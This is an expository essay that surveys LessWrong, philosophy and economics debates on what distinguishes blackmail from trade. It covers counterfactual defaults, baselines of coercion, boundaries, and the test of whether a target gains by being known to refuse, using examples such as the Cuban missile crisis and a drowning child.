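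The policy of refusing still goes badly for one refuser in twenty, who finds the bomber at the door and could save £900 by paying. Nesov compared this refuser's position to a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. You see tails. Paying now gets you nothing, although before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Someone who thinks you should pay already accepts that an outcome you know did not happen can give you a reason to act.

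Nesov then offered what he called his current guess, which was that in blackmail you give something up in the actual world to make that world less probable and better worlds more probable, whereas in Counterfactual Mugging you give something up to improve the outcome in another world. The refuser loses her car, but most bombers stay away because she is the kind of person who refuses.

Armstrong objected that this definition is too broad because it also fits the blackmailer. Someone who threatens nuclear war commits to a terrible outcome for himself to make defiance less likely. Nesov replied that the blackmailer can do more than shift probabilities. By not making the threat, he can also change what happens in the worlds where the victim would have given in, whereas the victim can only affect how probable the other worlds are. Armstrong asked for a toy model to compare with other situations,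 but Nesov didn't supply one.

In his reply, Nesov seems to concede much of what his critics wanted. He distinguishes the blackmailer from the victim by the blackmailer's option of not making a threat, the earlier choice they had accused him of leaving out. Elsewhere in the thread, he agreed that a decision procedure shouldn't treat the absence of an offer as irrelevant, even if the agent's observations rule it out. By the end of the 2010 discussion, he had moved from claiming that the default plays no part in the problem to claiming that nobody had explained how to reason about it.

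### What remains unexplained

The calculation with *r* and *y* assumes that the owner knows what the bomber would do under each of her policies, but she will follow only one of them. If she is going to pay, then "I refuse" is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false premise. Nesov asked one commenter why the assumption that the blackmailer never got in touch doesn't imply that the Moon is made of cheese.

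Kingreaper proposed changing as little as possible: we imagine the world just before the blackmailer made contact, alter his brain so that he decides against it, and let events run on, with the Moon as it was. This is how people normally think about what might have been, and Kingreaper said that nobody could make rational choices without it. Nesov accepted that people reason this way, but called the answer informal and said he wanted to know why the method works.

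He also had a more specific worry, which matters more for blackmail. When the owner imagines a world in which she refuses, it is unclear whether she should change only her own action or also the bomber's prediction of it. If she changes only her action, the bomber is still at the door and refusing costs her £900. If she changes his prediction too, he may never have come. Two people could each claim to have made the smallest possible change and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to pay.

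Functional decision theory also changes the prediction, but it takes the agent's model of what depends on what as an input and doesn't specify how to construct that model. Nesov thought that the correct action depends on how one reasons about impossible situations, and that it was unclear where the criteria for doing so correctly should come from.

The problem is harder if the threatener also chooses a whole policy. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In the discussion of *the game theory of blackmail*, another LessWrong post, one participant points out that if both players reason like this, every game becomes a simultaneous choice between complete policies, and it no longer matters who moved first. The owner can't treat *r* and *y* as given, because they describe a policy that the bomber is choosing at the same time. If the bomber chooses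 to threaten everybody, whatever he predicts, then *r* and *y* are both 1 and paying is better, because a policy of refusing no more prevents the threat than it would prevent a landslide. Evaluating whole policies explains why a missing world can matter, but it doesn't settle which policies two such agents will choose.

### The ultimatum game

Armstrong's practical objection that agents must resist threats and still trade applies here, because a designer can't build such an agent by telling it to trust a human feeling. Nesov had recognised the same need in 2010, but he identifies the difficulty without giving a criterion for resolving it. If he is right, the designer should work out when an agent should cooperate, and a definition of blackmail will follow from the answer. Until then, telling an agent to refuse blackmail is little more than telling it not to cooperate when it shouldn't.

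In the comments on Armstrong's post, the commenter wedrifid was more specific about the verdict. He suggested, "about two-thirds" seriously by his own account, that calling something blackmail is what it feels like from the inside to defect in an ultimatum game by rejecting the proposed division. He thought some arbitrariness was unavoidable, which is why established norms are so useful. In his view, people look mainly at whether the threatened act is bad, and will even call it a threat when someone merely describes what they will do if there is no deal.

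wedrifid admitted that there are exceptions, since some people give in to what they themselves call extortion. This is more awkward for him than for Nesov. A family that pays a ransom hasn't decided to defect, but its members may well feel the suggestion not to cooperate and override it because they are afraid. There are exceptions in the other direction too. A buyer who walks away from an overpriced car has rejected a division, and would rarely say that the seller had blackmailed him.

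Nesov nevertheless called wedrifid's proposal "a satisfactory reduction". He explained that in 2010 he had settled for the vaguer idea that one shouldn't cooperate, because he didn't want to rely on the status quo or on Schelling points, outcomes that people converge on because they stand out. Both had seemed to him about as confusing as blackmail itself. The ultimatum game gives "not cooperating" a precise meaning and explains why blackmail seems to have something to do with fairness.

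It has another advantage that bears directly on his original argument. In an ultimatum game, the players can measure their gains against what they would get after a rejection. Because the responder can still reject the offer, nobody has to reason about a world they already know is not the actual one.

But the letters are also a problem for this version. Compared with a refusal, paying the £40 leaves the holder and the target each better off by exactly 50. A responder who rejected only lopsided divisions would therefore pay. She needs some other standard to call the demand unfair. The obvious one is that he should have kept quiet for nothing, as he would have if he had never thought of asking, but that standard relies on the default again.

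## The view that blackmail is harm measured from a default

One response is to accept that the default is needed and define blackmail as a demand in which the threatener proposes to leave the target worse off than they would be under the default. Nesov's problem still applies, because the target already knows the default didn't happen. The definition also requires choosing a default, and people have proposed very different ones.

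### Armstrong's game tree

Armstrong drew a game tree that starts from a default. The threatener moves first and either keeps the default or makes a threat. The target then yields or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it.

For a proposal to be blackmail, the threatener must do best when the target yields, since otherwise the threat has no purpose. Yielding must also leave the target worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than dropping it or never having made it. Armstrong calls a proposal that meets these conditions a true threat. A true threat is blackmail if carrying it out would also leave the target worse off than the default.

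The payoffs from the letters and the MacGuffin show how the conditions work. In the last column, the payoffs are the same as the MacGuffin's, but the default is a sale at £20.

| Condition | Letters (default: silence) | MacGuffin (default: no sale) | MacGuffin (default: sale at £20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding is the threatener's best outcome | Yes, 40 | Yes, 50 | Yes, 50 |
| Yielding leaves the target below the default | Yes, −40 against 0 | No, 50 against 0 | Yes, 50 against 90 |
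| Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than the default or dropping it | Yes, −10 against 0 | No, 0 equals the default | Yes, 0 against 10 |
| Carrying out the threat leaves the target below the default | Yes, −90 against 0 | No, 0 equals the default | Yes, 0 against 90 |

Armstrong describes ordinary trade negotiations as a series of threats by both sides to walk away. A buyer may be disappointed when the seller walks away, but she is no worse off than if they had never met, so the last condition fails. A blackmailer who publishes the letters does leave the victim worse off than if they had never met.

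In the right-hand column, though, a collector who believes the owner should sell at £20, perhaps because everyone else sells at that price, will find that a demand for £60 meets every condition for blackmail. The tree can be used to identify blackmail only once someone has supplied a default, and it doesn't show how to find one.

A threat only works on someone who would rather yield than suffer it, so if yielding is worse than the default, suffering the threat must be worse still. That can make the last condition look redundant, but in what philosophers call a "throffer", which combines a threat with an offer, suffering the threat can be worse than the default while yielding is better. Suppose a man offers a shopkeeper £10 to close on Sunday, and says he will burn down her shop if she opens. If closing costs her £5, yielding leaves her £5 better off than the default, and refusing leaves her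 far worse off. Armstrong's conditions don't count this as blackmail, because she gains by yielding. That is reasonable if she would have taken the £10 anyway. But the threat also stops her from holding out for £50, and an account of blackmail that ignores this seems incomplete.

Armstrong was clear that this view of blackmail is not about fairness or niceness. A person can extort fair treatment from someone, and he thought many boycotts during the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

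### What is normal and what is owed

Philosophers have discussed the same problem under the heading of coercion since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay of that name. They usually call the default a "baseline". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry explains that they need one because a threat and an offer both have the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a drug company selling a life-saving medicine. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome the hearer likes less with the baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money don't normally get shot, while the drug company is making an offer because people who don't buy the medicine normally go without it.

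Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what people predict or what they are entitled to. To separate the two, he imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the two baselines statistical and moral. The owner's proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, since the slave would otherwise get his usual beating, but a threat relative to the moral one, since nobody should beat the slave or own him.

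Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so he has received a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) recounts a companion case in which the recipient prefers the usual course of events to the morally required one. A drug supplier who normally charges an addict $20 a dose now also demands that he perform an unpleasant task. We may suppose that morality requires the supplier to sell him nothing, but the addict would rather have the usual sale, so the new terms are a threat compared with that sale.

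This gets both cases right, but letting the target's wishes decide is risky. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ, and proposed that preferences should always set the baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that threatens to disconnect them for not paying is apparently coercing them. An agent that refused blackmail and chose its defaults this way could hardly buy anything.

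Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book set the standard for later work, relied on the moral baseline. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights. It is coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to yield. In one of his examples, a lifeguard demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but the lifeguard owes her the rescue, so the demand is a threat.

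Blackmail in the legal sense is a problem for this approach because the blackmailer may have every right to reveal the secret. Kiener reports that some philosophers add a further rule for such cases, under which a proposal is illegitimate if it unduly connects a permissible act to a demand. Threatening to report someone's crimes unless they join a clinical trial would break this rule, although reporting crimes is permissible. But the rule then relies mostly on the word "unduly" to separate blackmail from a hard but acceptable bargain, and that word needs its own definition.

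Some threats wrong nobody. In an example Zimmerman takes from Daniel Lyons, a donor who has funded a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and we may suppose that justice favours the demand. The college still faces a threat, much like the businesses in Armstrong's boycotts.

Zimmerman's main complaint is that a moral baseline makes the concept of coercion useless in argument. People accuse employers of coercing workers in order to show that the employers are doing something wrong. If we must first settle who is in the right, the accusation adds nothing. This matters less to an agent deciding whether to refuse a demand, since it doesn't need to prove that anyone has done wrong. The more practical problem for the agent is that it would need a fairly complete theory of rights before it could make even a simple purchase.

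Zimmerman instead asked how the recipient would fare without the proposer's interference. On his view, offering a destitute islander a job at starvation wages is not coercive in itself, but it is coercive if she is destitute because the employer stops anyone from building a boat, since the baseline is then her situation if she could leave the island. Harry Frankfurt also rejected the normal course of events as a baseline, because it is unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, illustrates his point with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is called the "subtraction baseline".

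### More candidates for the default

The contributors to the forum discussions mostly wanted a default they could state without a theory of rights. The simplest suggestion, from a commenter on Nesov's post, was what would have happened if the other person had never communicated with you. A commenter on Armstrong's tree put a similar idea in terms of regret: you would regret having met an extortionist, but not a trader who sold you something you badly needed. Unlike an insurer, which doesn't create the danger of fire, a protection racket has to burn something down or at least show that it could.

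Nozick used a test of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called an exchange unproductive if, among other things, the buyer ends up no better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. His example is paying for a blackmailer's silence. He did allow an author to charge for leaving a secret out of a book, but only as much as the omission would cost the author in royalties.

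That exception brings in the seller's own interests, which Baumann makes central in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were maximising its own utility. A photographer who would earn £500 by selling a picture to a newspaper isn't selling it to hurt anybody, and can ask the people in it for £500 instead. But threats can also be profitable, so a selfish agent who expects the target to give in will make one, and the threat becomes part of the default.

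MBlume, another commenter on Nesov's post, avoided this by defining the default as what the other player would do if it didn't model him as someone who responds to incentives. The other player would then have no reason to threaten him, and would do only what it wanted to do for its own sake. On this test, a bomber who would have stayed at home is a blackmailer, but one who enjoys explosions and would have come anyway is offering a trade.

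Will Sawin objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives isn't well defined, because we would still need to know what it does respond to. Nesov raised the related problem that MBlume's unresponsive self might give away $1,000 by default. A commenter on Armstrong's tree suggested a simpler version, in which the other party believes that neither trade nor extortion is possible, so there is no need to describe a strange version of the target. Armstrong liked this as a definition of the default, though he thought that honestly evaluating the counterfactual could be a problem.

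The commenter Larks proposed that people complain of blackmail when there is already a Schelling point and someone threatens to force them below it. In ordinary life, the Schelling point is for everyone to do nothing, because most people never interact with most other people. But Larks thought the point sometimes moves. If a child is drowning in a pond and someone will fish him out only for $1,000, the demand seems like blackmail, although nobody has threatened to do anything. Larks added that moral outrage acts as a commitment to punish anyone who departs from the Schelling point.

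### Critch's boundaries

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, came to the default from bargaining theory. Theorists often predict the deal two parties will reach by starting from the *disagreement point*, the payoffs they get if they reach no deal. But as with the letters and the MacGuffin, an agent's utilities have no natural zero, so something other than the payoffs has to determine the disagreement point.

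The standard models treat the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if negotiation fails, as constant. In practice, each party can change the other's outcome in response to what happens during the negotiation. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, you might go to the police instead of going home. A walk-away price is therefore of little use unless something protects the outcome a party gets by walking away. Critch notes that John Nash, who founded this branch of bargaining theory, wrote about this limitation of the models in 1953.

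Critch proposes that boundaries provide this protection. A boundary, in his sense, is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. To find the default, he first asks whether a physically strong boundary already exists between the parties, then whether a social convention protects it. If neither exists, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which positions they would occupy. If they would have, the default is for each party to withdraw behind its boundary and use its own resources there.

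Critch labels his proposals about boundaries as research ideas. They explain why violence seems different from a refusal to trade. A bomber crosses the owner's boundary, but a collector doesn't cross anyone's by going home instead of trading. The proposals work less well when two boundaries conflict, or when someone suffers harm that the other party didn't cause.

In a comment on Critch's post, Nesov suggested that there may be no single default that applies when bargaining fails. If the parties can't reach a bargain that respects both their boundaries, they escalate, and may then try to bargain again within tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If that fails, they escalate further. Each stage has its own default, so a party that breaks off a bargain over trade could find that the next negotiation is about how much of a war to have.

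### Three cases

Three cases from these discussions show how much depends on the choice of default. In the first, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and will publish them unless the couple pay a high price. The second is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States, the possible threatener, demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba and backs the demand with a blockade and the prospect of war. The third is Larks's drowning child. Suppose the man asking for $1,000 can swim and his target, someone on the bank, can't.

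| Default | Photographer | American demand over Cuba | $1,000 to save the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Blackmail: without him there are no pictures | Unclear: without the rivalry there might be no missiles | Offer: without him the child drowns |
| Expected course of events | Blackmail, unless he usually publishes | Changes as the crisis develops | Blackmail where swimmers usually help |
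| What morality requires | Blackmail if the couple have a right to privacy | Depends on who has the right to station missiles where | Blackmail if he has a duty to help |
| The other's own ends | Blackmail, unless publishing pays | Blackmail, unless Washington would attack anyway | Offer if he is an egoist |
| The other thinks the target ignores incentives | Blackmail if he came only to sell to couples | Blackmail, unless Washington would attack anyway | Blackmail if he would otherwise help |
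| Obvious focal point | Blackmail: strangers leave each other alone | Two candidates: no missiles, or the same rights as in Turkey | Blackmail: people save drowning children |
| Boundaries | Blackmail if convention protects private lives | Blackmail: an attack crosses a border, and basing missiles with an ally doesn't | Offer: walking away crosses no boundary |

On the natural reading of the story, the photographer counts as a blackmailer in every row. Armstrong showed that changing the details can change this. If the couple merely happened to be in the background of a picture of somebody else, the photographer is doing them a favour by suppressing it, and might reasonably charge for that. But perhaps he deliberately waits in places where lovers meet. Or perhaps no photographer does so deliberately, but those who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, leaving only those who happen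 to work near lovers.

That last version is a problem for MBlume's default. If one of the surviving photographers stopped believing that couples would pay, he would still stand in the same place, because he never went there for their money. By that test, his presence isn't a threat. But photographers of his kind are so numerous there only because couples do pay. A target who wants fewer photographers therefore has the same reason to refuse him as to refuse someone who planned it all.

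Even the facts of the Cuban case don't settle the default. According to Armstrong, the Americans thought it was obviously no missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought that countries could obviously station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. With the Soviet default, the American demand meets the conditions for blackmail in Armstrong's tree, because withdrawing leaves the Soviets below the default and war leaves them further below. With the American default, withdrawing only returns the Soviets to their earlier position, so yielding isn't worse than the default and the demand isn't blackmail. A third possible default is war, which seemed to be what would happen if nobody gave way once the Soviet ships were approaching the blockade. Armstrong remarked that practically nothing could count as extortion when measured from a nuclear war.

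The candidate defaults differ most clearly in the drowning child case, because the child is in danger before the swimmer says anything. If the default is that the swimmer is absent, or that he walks off without crossing a boundary, the child drowns, so a rescue for $1,000 is a bargain. If the default is what people should do or usually do, he is withholding a rescue to make money. MBlume applied his test to this case and found that the answer depends on the swimmer's character. Larks's request for $1,000 is blackmail if he would have saved the child anyway. The same request from Clippy, a forum character who would not have helped, would be trade.

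It is odd that the test counts the kinder swimmer as the blackmailer. It also counts the slave owner as a trader if he beats his slave for its own sake, since he would do so whether or not he expected the slave to respond, so his proposal to stop for a day is trade. As MBlume saw, the test also gives agents a reason to become cruel. But a decision theorist could accept these classifications. A refusal puts no pressure on a swimmer who is indifferent to the child, so the person on the bank had better pay. If the swimmer would rather save the child than watch him drown, there may be some point in holding out, though few people would risk the child's life to find out.

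### How much the choice matters

Armstrong responded to this disagreement by arguing that picking a default matters more than picking exactly the right one. Once people know the default, they can adjust their expectations and behaviour.

The MacGuffin example supports him. If both parties take no sale as the default, the collector willingly pays £60 and they gain 50 each. If both take a sale at £20 as the default, the owner doesn't hold out for more, and the owner gains 10 and the collector 90. The total is 100 either way. But if the owner's default is no sale and the collector's is a sale at £20, the owner insists on £60 because he sees it as a price, and the collector refuses because he sees it as blackmail. There is then no sale, and neither gains anything.

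With the same figures, the choice of default moves £40 from one party to the other, so agreement is difficult because each has a reason to argue for the default that suits it. In Armstrong's examples, one negotiator says that he needs a concession to satisfy his population, another that he can't be sure of controlling his army once it arrives, and a third that his president is crazy. Each claims to need help containing something that will happen by default, and none admits to making a threat. In a dispute over pay, a union can appeal to the company's long record of decent wages, and managers can reply that wages normally fall in a declining industry.

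Armstrong also wondered whether the default has to be something that could realistically happen. If one person has all the water and another has all the food, both will die unless they trade. Neither would choose not to trade, so perhaps the default is a trade that just keeps both alive. But then they have to settle part of the bargain before they can say what counts as blackmail in the rest of it.

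His answer is less convincing when people have time to prepare. If everybody agreed that embarrassing letters get published by default, each payment for silence would count as a fair purchase, and people would have a reason to look for letters. Baumann observes that potential targets try to limit the damage from future threats long before anyone makes one, whereas people try to make future trades easier. A bad default can therefore do harm even if everybody knows it and nobody ever carries out a threat.

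A commenter on Armstrong's tree suggested choosing defaults the way one might assign property rights, so that people don't have to negotiate just to correct a bad assignment. In the photographer's case, either he should be liable for taking such pictures or couples should take precautions, whichever is more sensible. Choosing defaults this way requires knowing how the negotiation would have ended. The commenter thought it was clear in advance that the missiles would have to leave Cuba, but others replied that it was not at all clear, given the precedent of Turkey.

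Baumann suggests another possible test, which is whether a practice helps or harms the average agent compared with a world without it. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would not help by default, such a law is technically extortion, but the average person gains from it and has reason to support it. Ordinary extortion destroys more value than it creates, so most agents have reason to oppose it unless they are confident that they will only ever be the threatener. The test gives a sensible verdict on the drowning child if free rescue is better for nearly everyone, but free rescue may not be better if payment would bring many more swimmers to the pond.

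### Strangers who cannot talk

Armstrong's reply assumes that people can learn what the default is. Strangers who can't communicate can't learn it, and each has to work out what the other will take it to be. They have no shared history on which to base expectations, and they may not share a morality. To use Baumann's or MBlume's default, each would need to know a lot about what the other wants.

A focal point is more promising, because people can find one without speaking. Larks's reason for thinking that doing nothing is usually the obvious default applies especially well to strangers, who have never done anything to or for each other. However, Nesov's doubts about Schelling points apply here. The concept helps describe how humans coordinate, but that is little reason to expect it to work for agents who may find quite different things obvious.

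Critch's veil of ignorance doesn't depend on communication either. He suggests that agents who would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries might "have already acausally agreed" to a convention that protects those boundaries. Each agent can work out what both would accept if neither knew which of them would be stronger, and can expect the other to do the same. He doesn't show that very different agents would recognise the same boundaries, or that a strong agent would care about an agreement it might have made before it knew its strength.

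Even if both agents reason in this way, they might agree only about cases like the letters, where the threatener would be the source of the harm. Leaving each other alone is an obvious default there, and it is also what each would do behind its own boundary. They might still disagree about the child in the pond. One agent might think that anyone who can easily save another from disaster should do so for nothing, while the other might think that it may ask for something in return. The second would then see itself as offering help, and the first would refuse the offer as blackmail.

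## The view that blackmail is a demand one gains by being known to refuse

Someone who applies the refusal test asks what she would want the other party to believe about her. She doesn't have to settle what the parties owe each other or what normally happens between them.

A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a noisy neighbour who offers to turn his music down for $10. In one version he plays it loud because he loves loud music, and in the other he does it so that people will pay him to stop. Suppose the noise bothers you as much as losing $30 would. In both versions, you can either put up with it or pay the $10. The commenter called only the second version extortion, because only there would you wish that he had never decided to make the offer.

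| Neighbour | Your payoff if he expects you to refuse | Your payoff if he expects you to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Loves loud music | −30 | −10 |
| Makes noise in order to be paid | 0 | −10 |

You want the music lover to know you will pay, because otherwise he will keep playing, but you want the other neighbour to be sure you won't.

A commenter on Armstrong's game tree stated the general rule that the target of extortion is better off if others know she is unwilling to respond to it, while a partner in trade is better off if others know she is willing to trade.

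Someone objected in the same discussion that this only gives defaults another name. The commenter replied that one particular counterfactual could be called the default, but that the word draws attention to norms, which seemed the wrong place to start. The word also suggests the wrong counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the other party had decided not to make the demand. The relevant counterfactual is how things would go if the target behaved differently, or if others believed that she would, and norms are relevant only if they affect that.

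So you need to know whether your neighbour would play music at night to people who never paid, not whether he has a right to play it. He has a reason to mislead you about this, since an extortionist wants you to think the noise would be there anyway. The commenter compared him to a seller who exaggerates the value of his goods, and thought this kind of deception was fairly simple compared with the problem of who gets to commit first.

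The refusal test is close to MBlume's default, but it better handles the photographers who work near lovers' meeting places out of habit. One couple's refusal wouldn't change their behavior, but they would go out of business if couples in general were known to refuse. The test covers this case if we apply it to the reputation of couples as a group.

A person can accept the test without accepting that refusing is rational. In a standard example from the philosopher Schwarz, Donald does better to pay his blackmailer, Stormy, than to expose her and let his indiscretion become public. But he would do better still if he were irrational enough to expose her and she knew it, because she would then leave him alone. On this view, a rational person wouldn't deserve the reputation for refusing that would protect Donald, whereas a functional decision theorist thinks a rational person would. The two sides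 disagree about what Donald should do, but both can agree, by the refusal test, that he is being blackmailed.

### What yielding pays for

The incentive behind the test is clearest before anyone makes a demand. SilasBarta, commenting on Nesov's post, pointed out that people who expect you to give in to blackmail will put their effort into digging up dirt on you or kidnapping your relatives, while people who expect you to trade will put it into acquiring things you might want. You would rather never face the blackmailers, whatever you would decide once they arrived, but you do want the traders to come, except where they are competing with you for the same goods.

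A careful blackmailer has to find out how much the target can pay, and the right demand can vary by a factor of ten or more between targets. She also has to arrange the information so that its release will hurt as much as possible, and perhaps cut the target off from people who could help. This work produces nothing the target wants. A payment covers its cost and makes it worth doing again, to the same person or someone else.

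In the thread about the noisy neighbour, someone asked why a commitment to refuse should be expected to prevent threats. The answer was that people who pay get a reputation among criminals and soon attract more extortionists. This assumes that threateners choose targets they expect to pay. It doesn't apply to a threatener who can't tell who would pay from who would refuse, so the value of refusing depends on how well threateners can predict what their targets will do.

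A sceptic in another discussion compared responding to a threat with deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The reply was that it rains just as often on people who carry umbrellas, whereas a threatener makes a threat because he expects it to change what you do. The same reply applies to Nesov's landslide.

The sceptic also offered three demands and asked which were threats: $5 or no hamburger; $60 or a lock on your storage unit; and a daily tip or a latte made with a little less care. By the refusal test, the hamburger is a trade, because a restaurant that knows you won't pay has no reason to feed you. The other two depend on facts the sceptic left out. If the storage company wants to clear out people who don't pay so that it can rent the space to others, it will lock your unit even if it knows you won't pay. A stranger who locks other people's units to collect $60 would leave yours alone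 if he knew you wouldn't pay. The barista is extorting tips if he makes worse lattes only for customers he hopes to train to tip, and would make a good one for a customer he knew would never tip.

Nesov guessed that a blackmail target gives up utility in the actual case to make that case less likely. This is the same incentive, seen from the position of someone who has already received the demand. In his simpler version, you wish that this weren't happening, and the right thing to do is whatever makes it as improbable as possible. If you refuse the neighbour who makes noise for money, you lose $30 instead of $10 tonight, but neighbours like him seldom bother people who would refuse. Refusing the music lover also costs you an extra $20, but it doesn't make him play less often.

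Economists have a related complaint about blackmail in the legal sense. Coase (1988), in *Blackmail*, argued that it wastes resources. The blackmailer spends time and effort uncovering a secret, then accepts money to keep it hidden, so nobody else learns anything.

This concerns the loss to society, while the refusal test concerns the interests of one target. The two usually give the same result, because the digging is both wasteful and bad for the target. But suppose the holder of the letters found them by chance. He has wasted almost nothing, yet the target would still gain if he knew she would refuse. Conversely, two shops may waste a fortune on competing advertisements, and their customers would still rather be known to buy things.

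Another commenter on Armstrong's tree, closer to the economists' view, suggested defining extortion as the use of costly resources to gain a better bargaining position in a zero-sum way. That definition covers the blackmailer's research. It also seems to cover a union that builds up a strike fund and a company that stockpiles goods before the strike, so it counts a good deal of ordinary bargaining as extortion.

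### What the Countess should be known for

The test doesn't specify whether "refusing" means refusing any deal with the Baron or only this one, and his three policies show that the difference matters. The table gives the Countess's payoff in each case, assuming the Baron predicts her correctly and then does what is best for himself.

| Baron's policy | She accepts it | She is known to refuse every deal | She is known to hold out for better terms |
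|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bargainer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard bargainer | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Blackmailer | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

If she refuses every deal, she defects whatever he proposes. The Baron then has nothing to gain from his bomb, so he defects too and she gets 1. That is worse for her than the honest bargain and better than the blackmail, so the test classifies the first as trade and the second as blackmail, as we would expect. The hard bargain also counts as trade, because she would get 0.5 less by refusing all deals.

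The last column assumes that she refuses only the terms on offer and anything worse. When facing blackmail, she could instead be known to accept nothing worse than the fair coin, and the Baron would then offer her the coin. When facing the coin, she could be known to cooperate only if he copies her move. He would copy it, because he prefers 3 to the 1 he would get if they both defected. She would then get 3 instead of 1.5, so the hard bargain is blackmail on this reading.

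But the honest bargain is also a demand one gains by being known to refuse. The Countess could insist that he always cooperate while she tosses a coin and cooperates only on heads. He would agree, because he would average 1.5, which is still more than 1, and she would average 4. So she gains by being known to refuse an even split as well as an uneven one.

A reputation for refusing every deal isn't a safe standard of comparison either. Suppose the Baron promises to toss his fair coin if she cooperates and threatens to use the bomb if she defects. She gets 1.5 by accepting and would get 1 with that reputation, so the proposal counts as trade despite the threat. A threatener can make a proposal look better than having nothing to do with him by adding a small benefit to the threat.

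Lawyers have the same difficulty. Ginsburg and Shechtman complain that the legal literature has no definition of blackmail that meaningfully separates it from clearly lawful threats in economic bargaining. If a key employee threatens to quit unless she gets a rise when her employer is especially vulnerable, that may be sharp practice, but it isn't a crime. Customers' threats to go elsewhere are even useful, because a competitive economy relies on them to discipline the market.

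An employer known to refuse every request for a rise would soon have trouble hiring anybody, but one known to refuse only requests made during a crisis might do well, because his staff would ask at quieter times. So for an employer too, the test's answer depends on which kind of refusal he has in mind.

### Aggrieved flatmates and purse owners

In the comments on Armstrong's 2013 post, Oscar Cunningham suggested a version of the test as a definition. Under his definition, your commitment is blackmail if it makes me wish I had already committed to refuse you if you made it, and had told you so. Armstrong answered that this was exactly his problem, since the definition covered every example he had come up with.

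In the MacGuffin example, a collector known to refuse to pay £60 may get it for £20, so when she faces a demand for £60, she wishes she had already committed to refusing. The same would be true of a demand for £30. Cunningham soon concluded that the whole problem was one of dividing gains from trade.

Under another definition, from the thread about the noisy neighbour, an offer is extortion if the target would probably do best had the other party assumed in advance that the target was certain to reject it, and the other party knows this. One participant responded with a series of counterexamples.

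In the first case, two flatmates care almost equally about having a clean home, but one of them has done all the housework, perhaps because the mess always bothers her slightly sooner. One day she announces that she will go on strike unless they share the work equally. Her flatmate realises too late that if he had committed to never doing housework, she would have had no reason to deliver the ultimatum. The definition therefore counts her as an extortionist, because he would have gained from that commitment.

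The second concerns a kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage unless he receives a million dollars and a safe escape. A rescuer tells him that he will die if he kills the hostage and live if he lets the hostage go. The kidnapper now wishes he had hired someone whose professional reputation depended on following the original instructions, whatever the kidnapper said later. That would have made the rescuer's threat useless, so the rescuer also counts as an extortionist.

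Someone else accepted this result and thought the rescuer's behaviour looked like textbook extortion in a good cause. The definition's defender did not accept it, and suggested that people don't call a threat extortion when it is a proportionate response to another threat. The defender added that if the rescuer had threatened the kidnapper's mother or his whole village, people would readily call both the rescuer and the kidnapper extortionists.

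He also imagined how such responses could escalate. A man demands a dollar and threatens to punch his victim on the nose. The victim threatens to kill the man's goldfish unless he withdraws the threat. The man threatens the victim's mother, the victim threatens genocide, and the man threatens to destroy the universe. The victim then hands over the dollar. Proportion seems to matter to our judgments here, but the refusal test doesn't measure it, and each person would have gained if the other had known that he wouldn't back down.

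In the last counterexample, a woman is carrying a purse down the street. A thief wants to take it, but expects her to kick, scratch and shout for help. She is in effect offering not to make trouble for anyone who leaves her purse alone. If he had dressed so frighteningly that resistance looked pointless, he might have been able to take it. He would have gained by being known to ignore her offer, and she knows that this is true of thieves in general. The definition therefore implies that she is constantly extorting good behaviour from everyone around her.

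### Threats and warnings

One repair is to require that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. Otherwise she is only giving a warning about what she will do in her own interest. An agent that refused every demand of the form "do this or you'll regret it" would quickly get into trouble. For example, a bank that tells a borrower to pay his mortgage or lose his house will follow through, because if he stops paying, it would rather have the house.

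*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of this in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she knows that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to press the button and he keeps his $10,000, whereas he ends up with $9,000 if she knows that he will pay.

Suppose everything else stays the same, but pressing the button now earns Alice $500. If she expects Bob to refuse, she presses it and he is left with nothing. If she expects him to pay, she takes his $1,000 instead and he keeps $9,000, so Bob should want her to know that he will pay. Her words may be the same as before, but they are now a warning and an offer to hold off for a price.

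Yudkowsky made a similar argument in reply to Armstrong. He thought a good definition should work even for agents that can't make commitments. If publishing the letters would leave their holder worse off, the holder wouldn't bother if the target ignored such threats. By that standard, demanding even an evening's conversation for the letters is still blackmail. Armstrong replied that agents without commitments could have other options that play the same role.

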